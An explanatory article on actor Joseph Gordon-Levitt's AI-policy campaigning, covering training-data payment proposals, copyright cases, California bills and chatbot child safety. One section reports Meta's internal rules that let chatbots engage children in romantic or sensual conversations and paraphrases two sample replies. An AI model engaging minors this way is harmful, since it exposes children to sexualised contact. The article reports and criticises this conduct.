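# Joseph Gordon-Levitt's AI-policy advocacy, 2023–2025

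## Who Gordon-Levitt is and what he did, in order

Joseph Gordon-Levitt, born in Los Angeles in 1981, is an American actor and filmmaker. He started acting as a child, spent six seasons in the television comedy *3rd Rock from the Sun*, and later appeared in films such as *500 Days of Summer*, *Inception* and *Looper*. He wrote and directed *Don Jon* (2013). He has also played Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and Travis Kalanick, a founder of Uber.

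Gordon-Levitt spent more than a decade running HitRecord, an internet company that paid people when it sold work built from their contributions. Since July 2023 he has campaigned on AI policy through op-eds, videos, petitions and a newsletter. HitRecord's payment rules are the closest he has come to putting into practice what he later asked of AI companies.

### HitRecord

Sources disagree about when HitRecord began. Built In's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt raises $6.4M for artist-collaboration app HitRecord* (2019) gives 2004. Guerrasio's *Collaborators Required*, a magazine profile from spring 2009, implies the same year by describing the venture as five years in the making. But the Television Academy's *Where the Art Is* (2021) says that Gordon-Levitt and his brother Dan set up the site in 2005 and added a message board two years later. There was probably no distinct founding moment. The site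 began as a single web page of his own videos and songs, and as late as 2009 he told Guerrasio that it had five to ten dedicated users. In January 2010, he and his co-founder Jared Geller relaunched HitRecord as a production company at the Sundance Film Festival.

Members mainly remixed each other's work. One might upload a melody, a second would add words and upload the result, and a third would make an animation to go with the song. Each was supposed to cite what they had built on, so that every piece had a page listing its sources and the works made from it. Under the terms that hitRECord (the company's older spelling) last revised in June 2018, members kept ownership of what they posted, but gave every other member permission to remix it on the site and gave the company a non-exclusive right to make money from it. Members could not fully withdraw these permissions. Someone who deleted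 a photograph, for example, had no right to remove it from works that others had already made with it.

When the company sold work to a broadcaster, publisher or brand, it kept half the profit and divided the rest among the people whose work was in the finished product. Staff listed the contributions, proposed a sum for each person, posted the proposal publicly and took comments for about two weeks before the company made the final decision. Gordon-Levitt told VentureBeat (2019) that a lead singer would get more than someone shaking a tambourine, and that these were human judgment calls. Members often wrote in to say that the staff had missed someone, or that one remix had led to another. Anyone who had influenced a piece could be credited, but under the written terms, money went to those whose work was in it.

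HitRecord paid its contributors modest sums. By mid-2019 it had 750,000 users and had paid out about $3 million since 2010. That is four dollars per user, though most of the money went to far fewer people. A good part of it did not depend on profit. The company set aside $50,000 for contributors to each episode of its television series *HitRecord on TV*, because a show can take years to turn a profit, if it ever does. That comes to $800,000 for the sixteen episodes of the first two seasons. The first episode had 426 contributors, so the average payment was about $117.

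In 2018 the game company Ubisoft invited fans to contribute to one of its games through HitRecord, and players complained that Ubisoft was cutting costs by crowdsourcing. Gordon-Levitt replied, according to Inquirer POP!, that Ubisoft saved little and that nobody there lost work. His reply addresses the complaint about jobs better than the one about unpaid labour. HitRecord's first commercially published book drew on more than 8,500 contributions and used the work of 67 people. The other contributors had worked for pleasure, which Geller said was what most members wanted.

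In early 2019 HitRecord raised its first venture capital, $6.4 million in a round led by Javelin Venture Partners. The company had covered its own costs since 2013, but its staff could lead only a limited number of projects, and the founders wanted software that would let any member start one. The individual investors included Steve Chen, a co-founder of YouTube, and David Rogier, the head of the online-course company MasterClass. Another $3.4 million in 2020 brought the total to $9.8 million, according to LA TechWatch (2020). HitRecord carried no advertising and in 2021 began selling subscription classes.

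Reports differ on what happened next. TechCrunch's *Actor and startup founder Joseph Gordon-Levitt worries that AI's biz model is…* (2026) introduces him as a founder who sold HitRecord to MasterClass in 2022. The original announcement described a narrower arrangement. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt and HitRecord Top Execs Join MasterClass* says that he and Geller became vice presidents at MasterClass and some of their staff took jobs there. The website stayed free and independent, and HitRecord remained the production company for his films and television. The company also said that nobody had bought or sold the community's content or data. That assurance mattered because the 2018 terms gave HitRecord a transferable licence to members' work.

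"Sold" therefore looks too strong, at least for the community and its archive. MasterClass hired a team. It is less clear whether any shares changed hands, and because Javelin and Rogier had invested in both companies, there may have been little difference between a hire and a sale. Either way, the collaborative business was over. *HITRECORD: Everything You Need to Know*, Steele's guide for students, dates the winding down of joint productions and classes to May 2022.

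### When he began to worry

Explaining his doubts at Sundance in early 2026, Gordon-Levitt told *The Hollywood Reporter* that in 2010 he had been as optimistic about social media as a person could be. The technology industry looked heroic to him then, and HitRecord was an attempt to use its tools for art.

A book changed his mind. While he was playing Snowden, for a film released in 2016, he read *Who Owns the Future?* by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the internet economy, in a printing with a new introduction about the Snowden disclosures. What he took from Lanier was an argument about a business model. A social media company gives its product away and earns its money from advertisers, so it does best when it holds users' attention for as long as possible and steers their behaviour on the advertisers' behalf. Then came 2016, which he remembers for Donald Trump's election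 and for Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook users' data in political campaigns. (The Cambridge Analytica affair became a major scandal only in 2018, so his memory has run two things together.)

People tend to tidy up the story of their opinions when they tell it ten years later, but a 2019 VentureBeat interview provides a check on Gordon-Levitt's. Well before chatbots were a public issue, he was already recommending a later book of Lanier's and complaining that ad-funded platforms taught people to measure their creativity in likes. He also said HitRecord would not move on the rule that anyone who contributes something that generates revenue deserves a fair piece of it, and he pointed out that Instagram did not work that way. He had therefore formed both of the complaints he later made about AI companies, that they take people's work and exploit people's attention, four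 years before his first op-ed on AI.

### Training data, residuals and the 2023 strikes

A generative model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often billions. To build one that writes, a developer collects an enormous amount of text, called training data, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software shows the model a passage, has it assign a probability to every token that might come next, and compares those probabilities with the actual next token. It then adjusts the values slightly to make the correct token more probable. After many repetitions, the model's predictions are good enough to produce fluent text. To do so, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers usually train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. Many image and video models instead learn to remove artificial noise from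 pictures, but they also need a huge stock of existing work.

Gordon-Levitt says the machine finds patterns in human work and, as he put it in a television interview that TheWrap reported in July 2023, "recombines and spits it out". He is right that the model depends on human work, since without it there would be nothing to predict. "Recombines" is less precise, because a finished model holds numerical values adjusted during training, not a library of works, although it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. This matters for anyone who wants to pay contributors, because a model's output comes without the kind of record that let people look up whose drawing was in the HitRecord film.

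The payment Gordon-Levitt proposed in 2023 takes its name from Hollywood residuals, which actors, writers and directors receive each time their past work is reused, as when a network reruns an episode or a streaming service carries an old film. Union contracts set the terms, and the money comes on top of the original fee. Camera operators and other crew do not get individual residual cheques; under their union's main contract, the equivalent money supports pension and health plans. Gordon-Levitt said in the same interview that he worried more about the crew than himself, so he was in effect asking for something broader than the residuals system.

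He was speaking during two strikes. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, had stopped work in May 2023, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA followed in July. Streaming pay and AI were large parts of both disputes. Writers feared that studios would have software draft scripts and then hire people for less money to fix them. Actors feared that a studio could scan them once and use the digital copy indefinitely. The agreements that ended the strikes that autumn limited both practices, including through rules on consent and pay for digital likenesses. They did not create continuing payments for people whose old work had trained a model. Gordon-Levitt had said in July that no single union could settle that issue and that it needed federal legislation.

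### How federal law overrides state law

Much of the legislation he went on to support came from the states, especially California, and Congress can override state laws. Under Article VI of the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a given subject. Courts can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or when federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state law.

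A federal moratorium on state AI laws would explicitly preempt them. Congress normally overrides state rules to make way for a national one, but a moratorium can remove them without putting anything in their place. A president's order to federal agencies cannot override state laws by itself, although the agencies can challenge those laws in court.

### Chronology, 2023–2025

- July 2023: publishes an op-ed in *The Washington Post*, which RadicalxChange's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt*, a short biography, lists as "If artificial intelligence uses your work, it should pay you".
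- September 2024: campaigns for SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models; after Governor Gavin Newsom's veto, he and the actor Mark Ruffalo call it a mistake in *TIME*.
- October 2024: criticises AI companies' use of human work at The Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference, as RightsTech's *Meet Hollywood's AI Doomsayer* records.
- Early 2025: starts a newsletter, *Joe's Journal*, in which, according to Celebitchy's *Joseph Gordon Levitt*, he discloses his wife's past role at OpenAI.
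- June 2025: speaks at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy.
- July 2025: writes a column on AI for *The Hollywood Reporter*.
- 30 September 2025: attacks Meta's chatbots in an opinion video for *The New York Times*.
- October 2025: releases a video appealing to Newsom over AI legislation.
- October 2025: signs the Superintelligence Statement, a call to prohibit AI that would outperform all humans at nearly everything until two conditions are met, as reported in TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development Until Safety Standards Are Met*.
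- 25 November 2025: Gordon-Levitt, in *Joe's Journal*, warns parents about AI toys.
- 8 December 2025: backs AB 412, a California bill to make AI companies disclose what data they have taken.
- 16 December 2025: announces the Creators Coalition on AI, which he founded with the director Daniel Kwan and others.

Gordon-Levitt made two statements in late 2025 that bear on the fight over a federal moratorium. In the video of 30 September, he said that Meta and other technology companies had launched two super PACs, political committees that may spend without limit, and were committing around $200 million to suppress AI regulation. Deseret News (2025) reported that he asked Americans not to vote for candidates who took the money. In December, according to Fortune (2025), he dismissed the race with China, a common argument for leaving AI companies alone, as "storytelling" and "hand-waving". Both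 statements concern resistance to regulation in general. He also opposed federal limits on the states' ability to write their own rules.

Gordon-Levitt's concerns did not grow steadily from small to large. He campaigned on catastrophic risk in September 2024 and returned to the issue of unpaid training data a month later. He had already spoken at a 2017 conference of effective altruists, a movement in which many regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

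His explanation has been consistent. KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt shares fears about AI at Utah conference* quotes him as an optimist who fears what happens when profit alone drives the technology. Yet demanding payment presupposes that companies will keep building these systems, while calling for prohibition means asking them to stop building one kind. Did his view of AI change between July 2023 and December 2025, or only the range of subjects he applied it to?

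## Paying people whose work trains AI

Gordon-Levitt's first op-ed on AI appeared in *The Washington Post* on 26 July 2023, during the Hollywood strikes. Its argument has five steps:

1. Generative AI can produce nothing until a developer trains it on a huge body of data.
2. People made that data.
3. Whenever a company earns money from the model's output, those people deserve residuals.
4. The same goes for doctors, engineers and almost anyone else who works with a computer.
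5. Companies have no incentive to pay, so legislators must change intellectual property law to make them.

Few people dispute that today's models depend on human work. The dispute is over whether depending on people's work creates a debt to them.

In passages that Fox News quoted, Gordon-Levitt called the scheme a "tall order" that would need technology nobody had built and would have to keep track of billions of people. Uproxx's sympathetic article, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Is Demanding That The AI Companies Pay Residuals*, ended with the hope that making AI companies pay might also stop AI from taking people's jobs. Gordon-Levitt, however, expected AI to threaten the jobs of the same people whose work had trained it, and thought residuals might give them some economic relief.

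### From a share to ownership

Residuals pay an actor when a network shows an episode again, but they don't let the actor stop the network from showing it. By 2025 Gordon-Levitt wanted people whose work trains AI to be able to refuse that use as well as be paid for it.

In June 2025 he told the Internet Governance Forum in Norway that "your digital self should belong to you". According to Deseret News, he meant people's writings and voices, but also their connections, experiences and ideas. Copyright protects writings but not ideas or experiences, so he was now asking for a new kind of property. The United Nations (2026) later appointed him its first Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance.

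Gordon-Levitt responded to Donald Trump in a July 2025 column for *The Hollywood Reporter*. At an AI summit in Washington on 23 July, Trump had said that paying for every book or article a model learns from was "not doable" and that China was not doing it (Publishers Weekly, 2025). He also said that a person who gains knowledge from reading an article has not broken copyright law. Officials later told Politico that the administration thought the courts should decide. Gordon-Levitt's headline accused Trump of "groveling before Big Tech", and his column called the use of training data a "clear case of theft". Two days before Trump spoke, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill closer to Gordon-Levitt's view. It would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted work or personal data without explicit consent.

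That November, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, he compared people who post on large platforms to serfs on land that belonged to kings. He said a serf who claimed his own plot would once have sounded crazy, but that societies prospered when ordinary people could own land. He published the transcript as *Your digital self should belong to you* (2025).

The analogy's economic argument works better than its moral one. People do tend to invest more in what they own. But a king who owns a field keeps the serf from owning it, while a novelist whose book has trained a model still has the book and its copyright. The novelist loses out later, if the model's output draws away the novel's readers.

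Ownership also creates a problem for the film crews he worried about in 2023. Studios own the copyright in most films, including his, so without new legislation, a rule that pays owners would pay companies such as Disney, and the money might never reach camera operators. The director Daniel Kwan raised the ownership problem in a conversation that Gordon-Levitt published as *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community* (2026). Gordon-Levitt offered no mechanism for solving it, but replied that people had signed those contracts before anyone imagined films being used to train AI, that doctors do not own the medical records they write either, and that there should probably be new legislation.

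### How the payments would work

Gordon-Levitt set out his plan most fully in a newsletter post of 9 December 2025, *If AI businesses use your content or data, HOW should you be paid?* Under it, a company could train only on the work of people who had opted in. Those people could name a price, rule out uses such as pornography or political advertising, and bargain through guilds. Outside auditors would check what the company did. Agencies modelled on ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters, would enforce the rules.

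Under Gordon-Levitt's proposal, an AI company would work out how much revenue each output brought in and put part of it into a pool. He suggests half as a benchmark, because YouTube gives its creators roughly half of its advertising revenue. Software would then rank the training data by how much each item contributed to that output, and the company would divide the pool accordingly. He wants a ranking because equal shares would be tiny and give nobody a reason to do better work.

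Gordon-Levitt's favourite example is a pair of 15-year-olds, in Mumbai say, who use AI to make a film in their bedroom that looks as good as *The Avengers*. He supports this, but if the film makes money, he wants the people whose work went into the tools to get some of it. If the film earned $1 million, half went into a pool for those people, and the model was trained on ten million works, an equal share would be five cents per work. If software identified the thousand works that mattered most and the company gave them half the pool, each of those would earn $250 and each of the others about two and a half cents.

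The numbers are invented, but they reveal a gap in the plan. YouTube splits its money between two parties, but this plan involves three: the teenagers, the AI company and the people behind the training data. Gordon-Levitt does not make clear whose revenue would go into the pool. If it is the film's, the teenagers give half their earnings to strangers. If it is only what the AI company charged them, say $200 in subscription fees, the pool holds $100 and the thousand leading works earn five cents apiece. His complaints about AI companies fit the second reading, but his remark in Lisbon about the film's earnings, "let's split it up", fits the first. His answer to teenagers who resent sharing was that once their film succeeds, an AI company may train on it, and they will then want a share themselves.

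Gordon-Levitt is less supportive of lump sums. In Lisbon he complained that news organisations were accepting "one and done" buyouts that also forgave years of unpaid use. Smaller creators may not get even a buyout. Jack Conte, who runs the membership platform Patreon, complained in March 2026 that AI companies made deals with companies like Disney and ignored everyone else (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

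The best-known lump sum is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay in a settlement with authors over pirated copies of books. Rude Vulture, an entertainment site, put the number of books covered at about 468,000, which works out to a little over $3,000 per book before legal fees. A lawyer it quoted instead divided the money among all the books Anthropic had copied, and got just over $200 per book.

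At $150 a year, a continuing share would take twenty years to reach $3,000, and at five cents a film it would take sixty thousand films. A lump sum is certain and can be paid without any tracing. A continuing share leaves the author with the risk, since it pays well only if the work remains important to a product that keeps making money. Gordon-Levitt knows the appeal of money up front, since HitRecord set aside a flat sum for contributors to each television episode, but he argues that a lump sum cannot grow with an AI company's revenue. The Anthropic settlement also dealt with past copying and gave no licence for future training. At a trade event in January 2026, he urged creators not to sign away claims over earlier use because he expected the law to support his position eventually.

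### Tracing an output to its sources

The plan depends on the ranking. In December 2025, Gordon-Levitt conceded that the technology for it did not exist, though he said credible technologists thought someone could build it. At Sundance a month later, he again conceded that it did not exist.

The natural way to define a work's contribution to a model's output is to remove the work from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much less probable the output becomes. Doing this for millions of works would be too expensive, so researchers calculate an estimate from how strongly each training passage shifts the model's internal values towards producing that output.

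In research presented in 2025, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google searched more than 160 billion tokens of a mid-sized language model's training text for passages that influenced its answers. Their method was the best they tried for this purpose, but a keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact in question. The two kinds of passage overlapped somewhat more as models grew. Designers of a payment system would have to choose whether to pay the writer who influenced an answer or the writer who supplied the information.

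The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used a simpler method the same year. Its tool OLMoTrace finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and the model's training text in a few seconds. This is possible because the institute publishes that text. A match proves that the words were in the data, but not that they caused the answer.

Rough tracing is feasible where the data is open, but neither result comes close to a royalty statement. More computing power would not solve every problem. If a thousand detective novels taught a model the same conventions, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each novel's measured contribution would be close to zero even though the model depended on the group. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a related point in a 2024 interview excerpted by Willison (2024), saying that Meta would leave out creators' work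 if they demanded it and that the outcome would not change much. This is probably true of any one creator but not of all of them together, which is a good argument for the collective bargaining that Gordon-Levitt's plan allows.

Money could also reach people without any tracing. In *Consent and Compensation*, Pasquale and Sun (2024) propose a levy on AI providers to pay copyright owners whose work was used without a licence. Owners who objected could opt out. The International Center for Law & Economics discusses a clearinghouse that would sell blanket licences for large groups of owners, as music societies do, though it sees significant hurdles there too. Both schemes are cruder than what Gordon-Levitt wants but could probably start sooner.

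### Learning without paying

Thomas Knapp, a libertarian columnist, accepts that models learn from human work but denies that anyone owes anything for it. In The Garrison Center's *Almost Everything's Residual, But Not Everyone Is Owed Residuals*, he points out that residuals are a benefit that unions negotiated with studios, not a general principle. He argues that almost everything people do builds on what others worked out before them, and that nobody pays the heirs of whoever invented the wheel. Gordon-Levitt himself learned from teachers and other people's performances, and presumably does not pay them a share of his earnings from *Inception*. Knapp sees no reason for a model's owner to pay for the same kind of learning.

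Gordon-Levitt's best-known answer to the comparison between AI training and human learning is in his 2025 column: "These tech products are not people." That is true, but it does not explain why the difference should matter to the person whose work trained them. The rule he gave in Lisbon, that anyone may remix his work until they make money from it, does not explain this either, because human directors also make money from what they have learned.

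A stronger answer is that a student who learns from *Looper* becomes one more director competing for work, while a company whose model has learned from every film can compete with all their makers at once. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) warn in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* that artists with a distinctive style may find it nearly impossible to sell new work once a machine can produce very cheap substitutes. Gordon-Levitt made the economic part of this argument at a summit in New York in June 2025, when he said that people who cannot earn anything from creative work lose an incentive to excel at it. The argument concerns the future supply of human work, and it holds even if nobody has stolen anything.

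The Lexington Institute's *How Hollywood Threatens U.S. AI Supremacy* criticizes the wider claim that people own all the data they produce, arguing that they could then sue a yearbook company for putting their school photograph online. The December plan softens this objection because it concerns AI training and pays only when an output earns money. But its consent requirement would still apply to a photograph worth a fraction of a cent. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Copyright* observes that an appeal to consent does not settle the matter, since copyright law lets people read a book or write a parody without asking. Supporters of a consent requirement still have to show why training is different.

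### Fair use in court

To decide whether a use of copyrighted work is fair, American judges weigh its purpose (including whether it transforms the original), the nature of the original, how much of it was used, and the effect on the original's market. According to TheWrap's *High Anxiety*, OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that training is transformative because its models create something new. Gordon-Levitt was one of more than 400 people who signed a letter asking the administration to reject the looser copyright rules that OpenAI and Google wanted.

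Courts split in 2025 over whether training AI on copyrighted work was fair use. In February a judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal-research startup that had trained its AI on material from its competitor Thomson Reuters. The Columbia Journalism Review explained that the product's output competed directly with that material. On 23 June, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and likened it to teaching schoolchildren to write. He also ruled that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, so Anthropic faced a trial over piracy until it settled.

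Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. In his view, a company that uses books to build a tool that can produce endless competing works will often need permission.

Two judges of the same court had already disagreed, within a week, over Trump's comparison of AI training to a person reading. "Theft" is too strong a word for the law as it stood after these rulings, at least where a company had bought the books it used. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was over pirated books, and Alsup had accepted the training itself. Gordon-Levitt's proposal does not depend on winning the fair use argument, though. In the December post he sets the legal dispute aside, and he told Kwan that legislators should keep copyright's principles and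 rewrite the details.

### California's AB 412

SAG-AFTRA (2025), a sponsor of AB 412, said the bill would require developers to answer copyright owners who ask about the use of their work in training, and would let owners sue developers who fail to answer. The bill would not pay anyone, but it matters to Gordon-Levitt's plan because people cannot claim a share if they do not know that a company used their work. In the video *AI companies are robbing everyone* (2025), he urged the legislature to pass the bill and complained that the companies keep their training data secret.

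The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the bill would help the companies it was aimed at. Google can hire people to work out which of millions of files have a copyright registration. A two-person startup would have to do the same work, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each violation, and might sell the business or close. The exemption for non-commercial work covered only academic and government institutions, so hobbyists could face lawsuits too.

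Gordon-Levitt did not mention small developers in the video. He usually responds to claims that tracking is impossible by saying it would merely hurt the companies' profits. That may be fair to Google, but it does not help small developers. Asteria, a film studio co-founded by the actor Natasha Lyonne, comes closest to a practical answer by using models trained on licensed material. Kwan admits that this makes the technology slower and perhaps less good. A developer who licenses everything from the start can keep a list, but someone who adapts another company's model often cannot know what went into it, and EFF is right to worry about that person. An exemption for small developers would meet much of the objection.

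The bill cleared an Assembly committee in March 2025. It stalled in the state Senate that summer and legislators held it over until 2026, so it was still pending when Gordon-Levitt made his appeal. It is unclear whether the bill passed before the session closed at the end of August 2026.

### The claim that models hold only human intelligence

In Lisbon, Gordon-Levitt said there was "no actual intelligence inside these models other than the human intelligence" that went into their data, a stronger claim than that models depend on people. He had been moving towards this view since at least October 2024, when RightsTech recorded him calling the term "artificial intelligence" a sleight of hand.

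The claim was doubtful in 2025 and is hard to defend now. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades or longer. In November these came to include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The training data could not have contained the proof, because no one had it. Developers also train models by having them attempt problems and reinforcing what leads to correct answers. People write many of the problems and build the checking software, but the reasoning that succeeds may be new.

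The proof still rests on generations of human number theory, as a defender could reply, but so would a proof by a human mathematician, and nobody concludes that the mathematician has no intelligence of their own. If building on other people's work means that all the intelligence is theirs, Knapp's point about teachers and the wheel applies even more strongly.

Gordon-Levitt's case for payment does not depend on the claim. A baker owes the miller for flour even though baking takes skill. Gordon-Levitt told TheWrap in March 2025 that AI products were worth "exactly $0" without human data, but they would also be worth nothing without chips or engineers, so this does not determine how large the share should be. In the same interview he complained that companies acted as if only "our half of the value" deserved money, which implies that the companies do contribute half. The proofs weaken any argument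 for a very large share, particularly if models come to learn more from their own attempts and less from people's work.

Gordon-Levitt has kept to this theme. In *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Compares AI Actor Tilly Norwood to Donald Duck*, Lavin (2026) reports his argument that Norwood, an AI character marketed as an actress, is a creation of artists and not a performer. This argument is easier to defend than one about what software can do, because it concerns who counts as a performer.

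### The Creators Coalition on AI

Gordon-Levitt says he is not against AI, "not even a little bit", and he told Fortune's conference in December 2025 that he would use tools that compensated creators. The Creators Coalition on AI, announced that month, takes the same position. By his account, Daniel Kwan started it and he joined early. HOLA! names Natasha Lyonne alongside them at the launch. The coalition's four concerns are copyright, jobs, safeguards against deepfakes and other misuse, and the protection of human creativity. One of its first acts was to bring together the leaders of Hollywood's unions, including those representing crew members and drivers. In January 2026 it was still run by volunteers and looking for an executive director.

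Some supporters asked why it did not demand a ban on generative AI. Kwan, who says he has little use for the technology, answered that it was already here, that a ban would drive it underground, and that anyone who asked for one would be laughed out of the rooms where decisions are made. Gordon-Levitt agreed that asking for a ban would sideline them.

Gordon-Levitt and Kwan disagreed about speed. The coalition's launch statement, quoted in No Film School's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Breaks Down Why AI's Current Model Fails Creators*, contrasts people who want to do this fast with people who want to do it right. Gordon-Levitt told Kwan that he bristled at talk of slowing down and would rather go fast and steer. By September 2026 he sounded less patient, saying at a dinner covered by Dodds (2026) in *The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down* that AI companies were operating in a way that ought to get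 them shut down. He was still objecting to the companies' behavior, which he had said from the start would not change unless the law forced it to.

Kwan worried that the copyright problem would be solved too easily. He said executives would eventually strike a deal because their profits depend on it, and then everyone would declare AI ethical and lose interest in the people whose jobs it had taken. He wanted AI companies to pay for retraining and perhaps an automation tax. Gordon-Levitt agreed with nearly all of this, but he did not think a business would ever pay for these things voluntarily.

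## Chatbots, children and the power of states to regulate

Gordon-Levitt's case for protecting children from chatbots starts from the same complaint as his case for payment, that AI companies will do whatever makes money unless the law stops them. Fortune reported him as saying at its Brainstorm AI conference in December 2025 that a company that takes the "high road" risks losing to a competitor on the "low road". On this argument, parents cannot rely on a company's own rules, and legislators have to step in. In January 2026 he told a Utah committee, in testimony he published as *Child Safety Before Profit*, that the federal government had not done so, "but thank goodness the states are stepping up". It follows that Congress should leave the states free to act.

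The competition argument is better than his blunter claim in Utah that making money is these companies' only guiding principle. A firm can care about children and still hesitate to restrict a product that its rivals offer freely. But the competition argument supports one national law at least as well as fifty state laws. His case for state laws depends on Congress failing to pass a decent law of its own.

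### Meta's chatbot rules

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg released a video promising everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them reach their goals and be better friends. Gordon-Levitt filmed a reply and sent it to *The New York Times*, which published it on 30 September. He posted the longer original in *I co-starred with Mark Zuckerberg in a new video*, explaining that the newspaper had cut it to make it snappier.

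His evidence was an internal Meta document that Jeff Horwitz had revealed on 14 August in Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025). The document, more than 200 pages long, told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Gordon-Levitt read out two sample exchanges. In one, a user mentions being in high school, and the chatbot replies with a love scene. In the other, a user claims to be eight and to have taken off their shirt, and the chatbot replies by admiring their body.

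The core of the video is accurate. Meta confirmed to Horwitz that the document was authentic, and according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. But Gordon-Levitt left out some facts that favour Meta. The same rules barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and the document warned that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal. More than six weeks before the *Times* published the video, Meta had also removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children. In his longer version, Gordon-Levitt said only that a spokesperson had apologised and promised "some adjustments".

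Meta's conduct in August still supports his point about self-regulation. The company removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. It said its policies had always prohibited such conversations but admitted enforcing them inconsistently. It also declined to release the revised document.

The claim that Meta's algorithms are "designed to prey on kids" goes further than the evidence. The document shows what Meta was willing to tolerate. Gordon-Levitt explained that tolerance by extending his earlier complaint about ad-funded companies to chatbots. That December, he told Utah's AI summit that forming a relationship with users is a great way to hold their attention, KSL reported. This incentive is plausible, but Reuters reported no instruction in the document telling staff to court children for that purpose. Gordon-Levitt acknowledged that sample answers cannot show how many children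 received similar ones, though *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers.

Gordon-Levitt calls the closeness that chatbots simulate "synthetic intimacy", and argues that it cannot develop a child's brain as human contact does. His argument draws on conversations with Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist best known for his work on smartphones, so applying that work to chatbots is partly guesswork. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told California legislators that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025, and that about a third of users reported negative experiences.

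Officials reacted before Gordon-Levitt did. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) announced a Senate investigation and demanded every version of the rules. *AI Companions & Harms to Children* (Nguyen, Meyer and Levine) also lists a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a warning from 44 state attorneys general to technology companies.

### Meta's reply

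The day after the video appeared, Meta spokesman Andy Stone asked on X what qualified an "actor and filmmaker" to weigh in on AI and "make a bunch of inaccurate claims". He suggested the explanation was that Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, had sat on the board of OpenAI, a Meta rival. He said the *Times* had buried this fact in the video's last two seconds. According to TheWrap's *Meta Suggests Joseph Gordon-Levitt Is Against Its AI*, the newspaper replied that the connection was "indirect and non-pertinent" and had been clearly disclosed.

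Only the charge of inaccuracy addresses the evidence, and Stone did not identify any inaccurate claim in his post. His best point would have been what he told Reuters in August, that Meta had already removed the passages. Gordon-Levitt's profession hardly matters when he is reading from a document that Meta has authenticated.

Viewers were entitled to know about McCauley, and two seconds at the end is a weak disclosure. Gordon-Levitt had told his newsletter readers about her role in early 2025, according to Celebitchy, but the transcript of his longer video does not mention it.

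Her role is a weak explanation for his attack on Meta, though. McCauley was one of the directors who removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, and she lost her seat after he returned. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* recounts that she and another former director later accused Altman in *The Economist* of fostering a "toxic culture of lying". Two weeks after the *Times* video, Gordon-Levitt was attacking OpenAI by name. If his marriage shaped his views, it probably made him more suspicious of AI companies in general.

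### California's two chatbot bills

In the longer video, Gordon-Levitt urged people to vote on AI in state elections, because regulation would probably come from the states first. On 13 October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, signed one bill on companion chatbots and vetoed another.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm and engaging in erotic interactions. In his veto message, reproduced in the California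 Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he wrote that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these products at all.

On 15 October Gordon-Levitt posted a video calling SB 243 a "do-nothing bill" and Newsom "too scared" to sign AB 1064, which he considered better. "Do-nothing" is unfair to a law with these requirements, but he had grounds for preferring AB 1064. Much of what Meta's rules allowed was romantic or sensual but not sexually explicit, so SB 243 might not cover it. AB 1064 also covered erotic interactions. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that Common Sense Media and other groups had withdrawn support for SB 243 because they thought negotiators had weakened it.

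Newsom's objection was reasonable too. Chatbots generate text probabilistically, so no developer can guarantee that one will never say a particular thing. Industry opponents pointed out that the bill also prohibited putting a child's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy, which could stop a chatbot from playing along when a seven-year-old asks about Santa Claus. But AB 1064 applied only to chatbots that remember personal details, ask unprompted questions about feelings and sustain a dialogue about private matters. A company could have avoided a total ban by switching off some of those features for minors.

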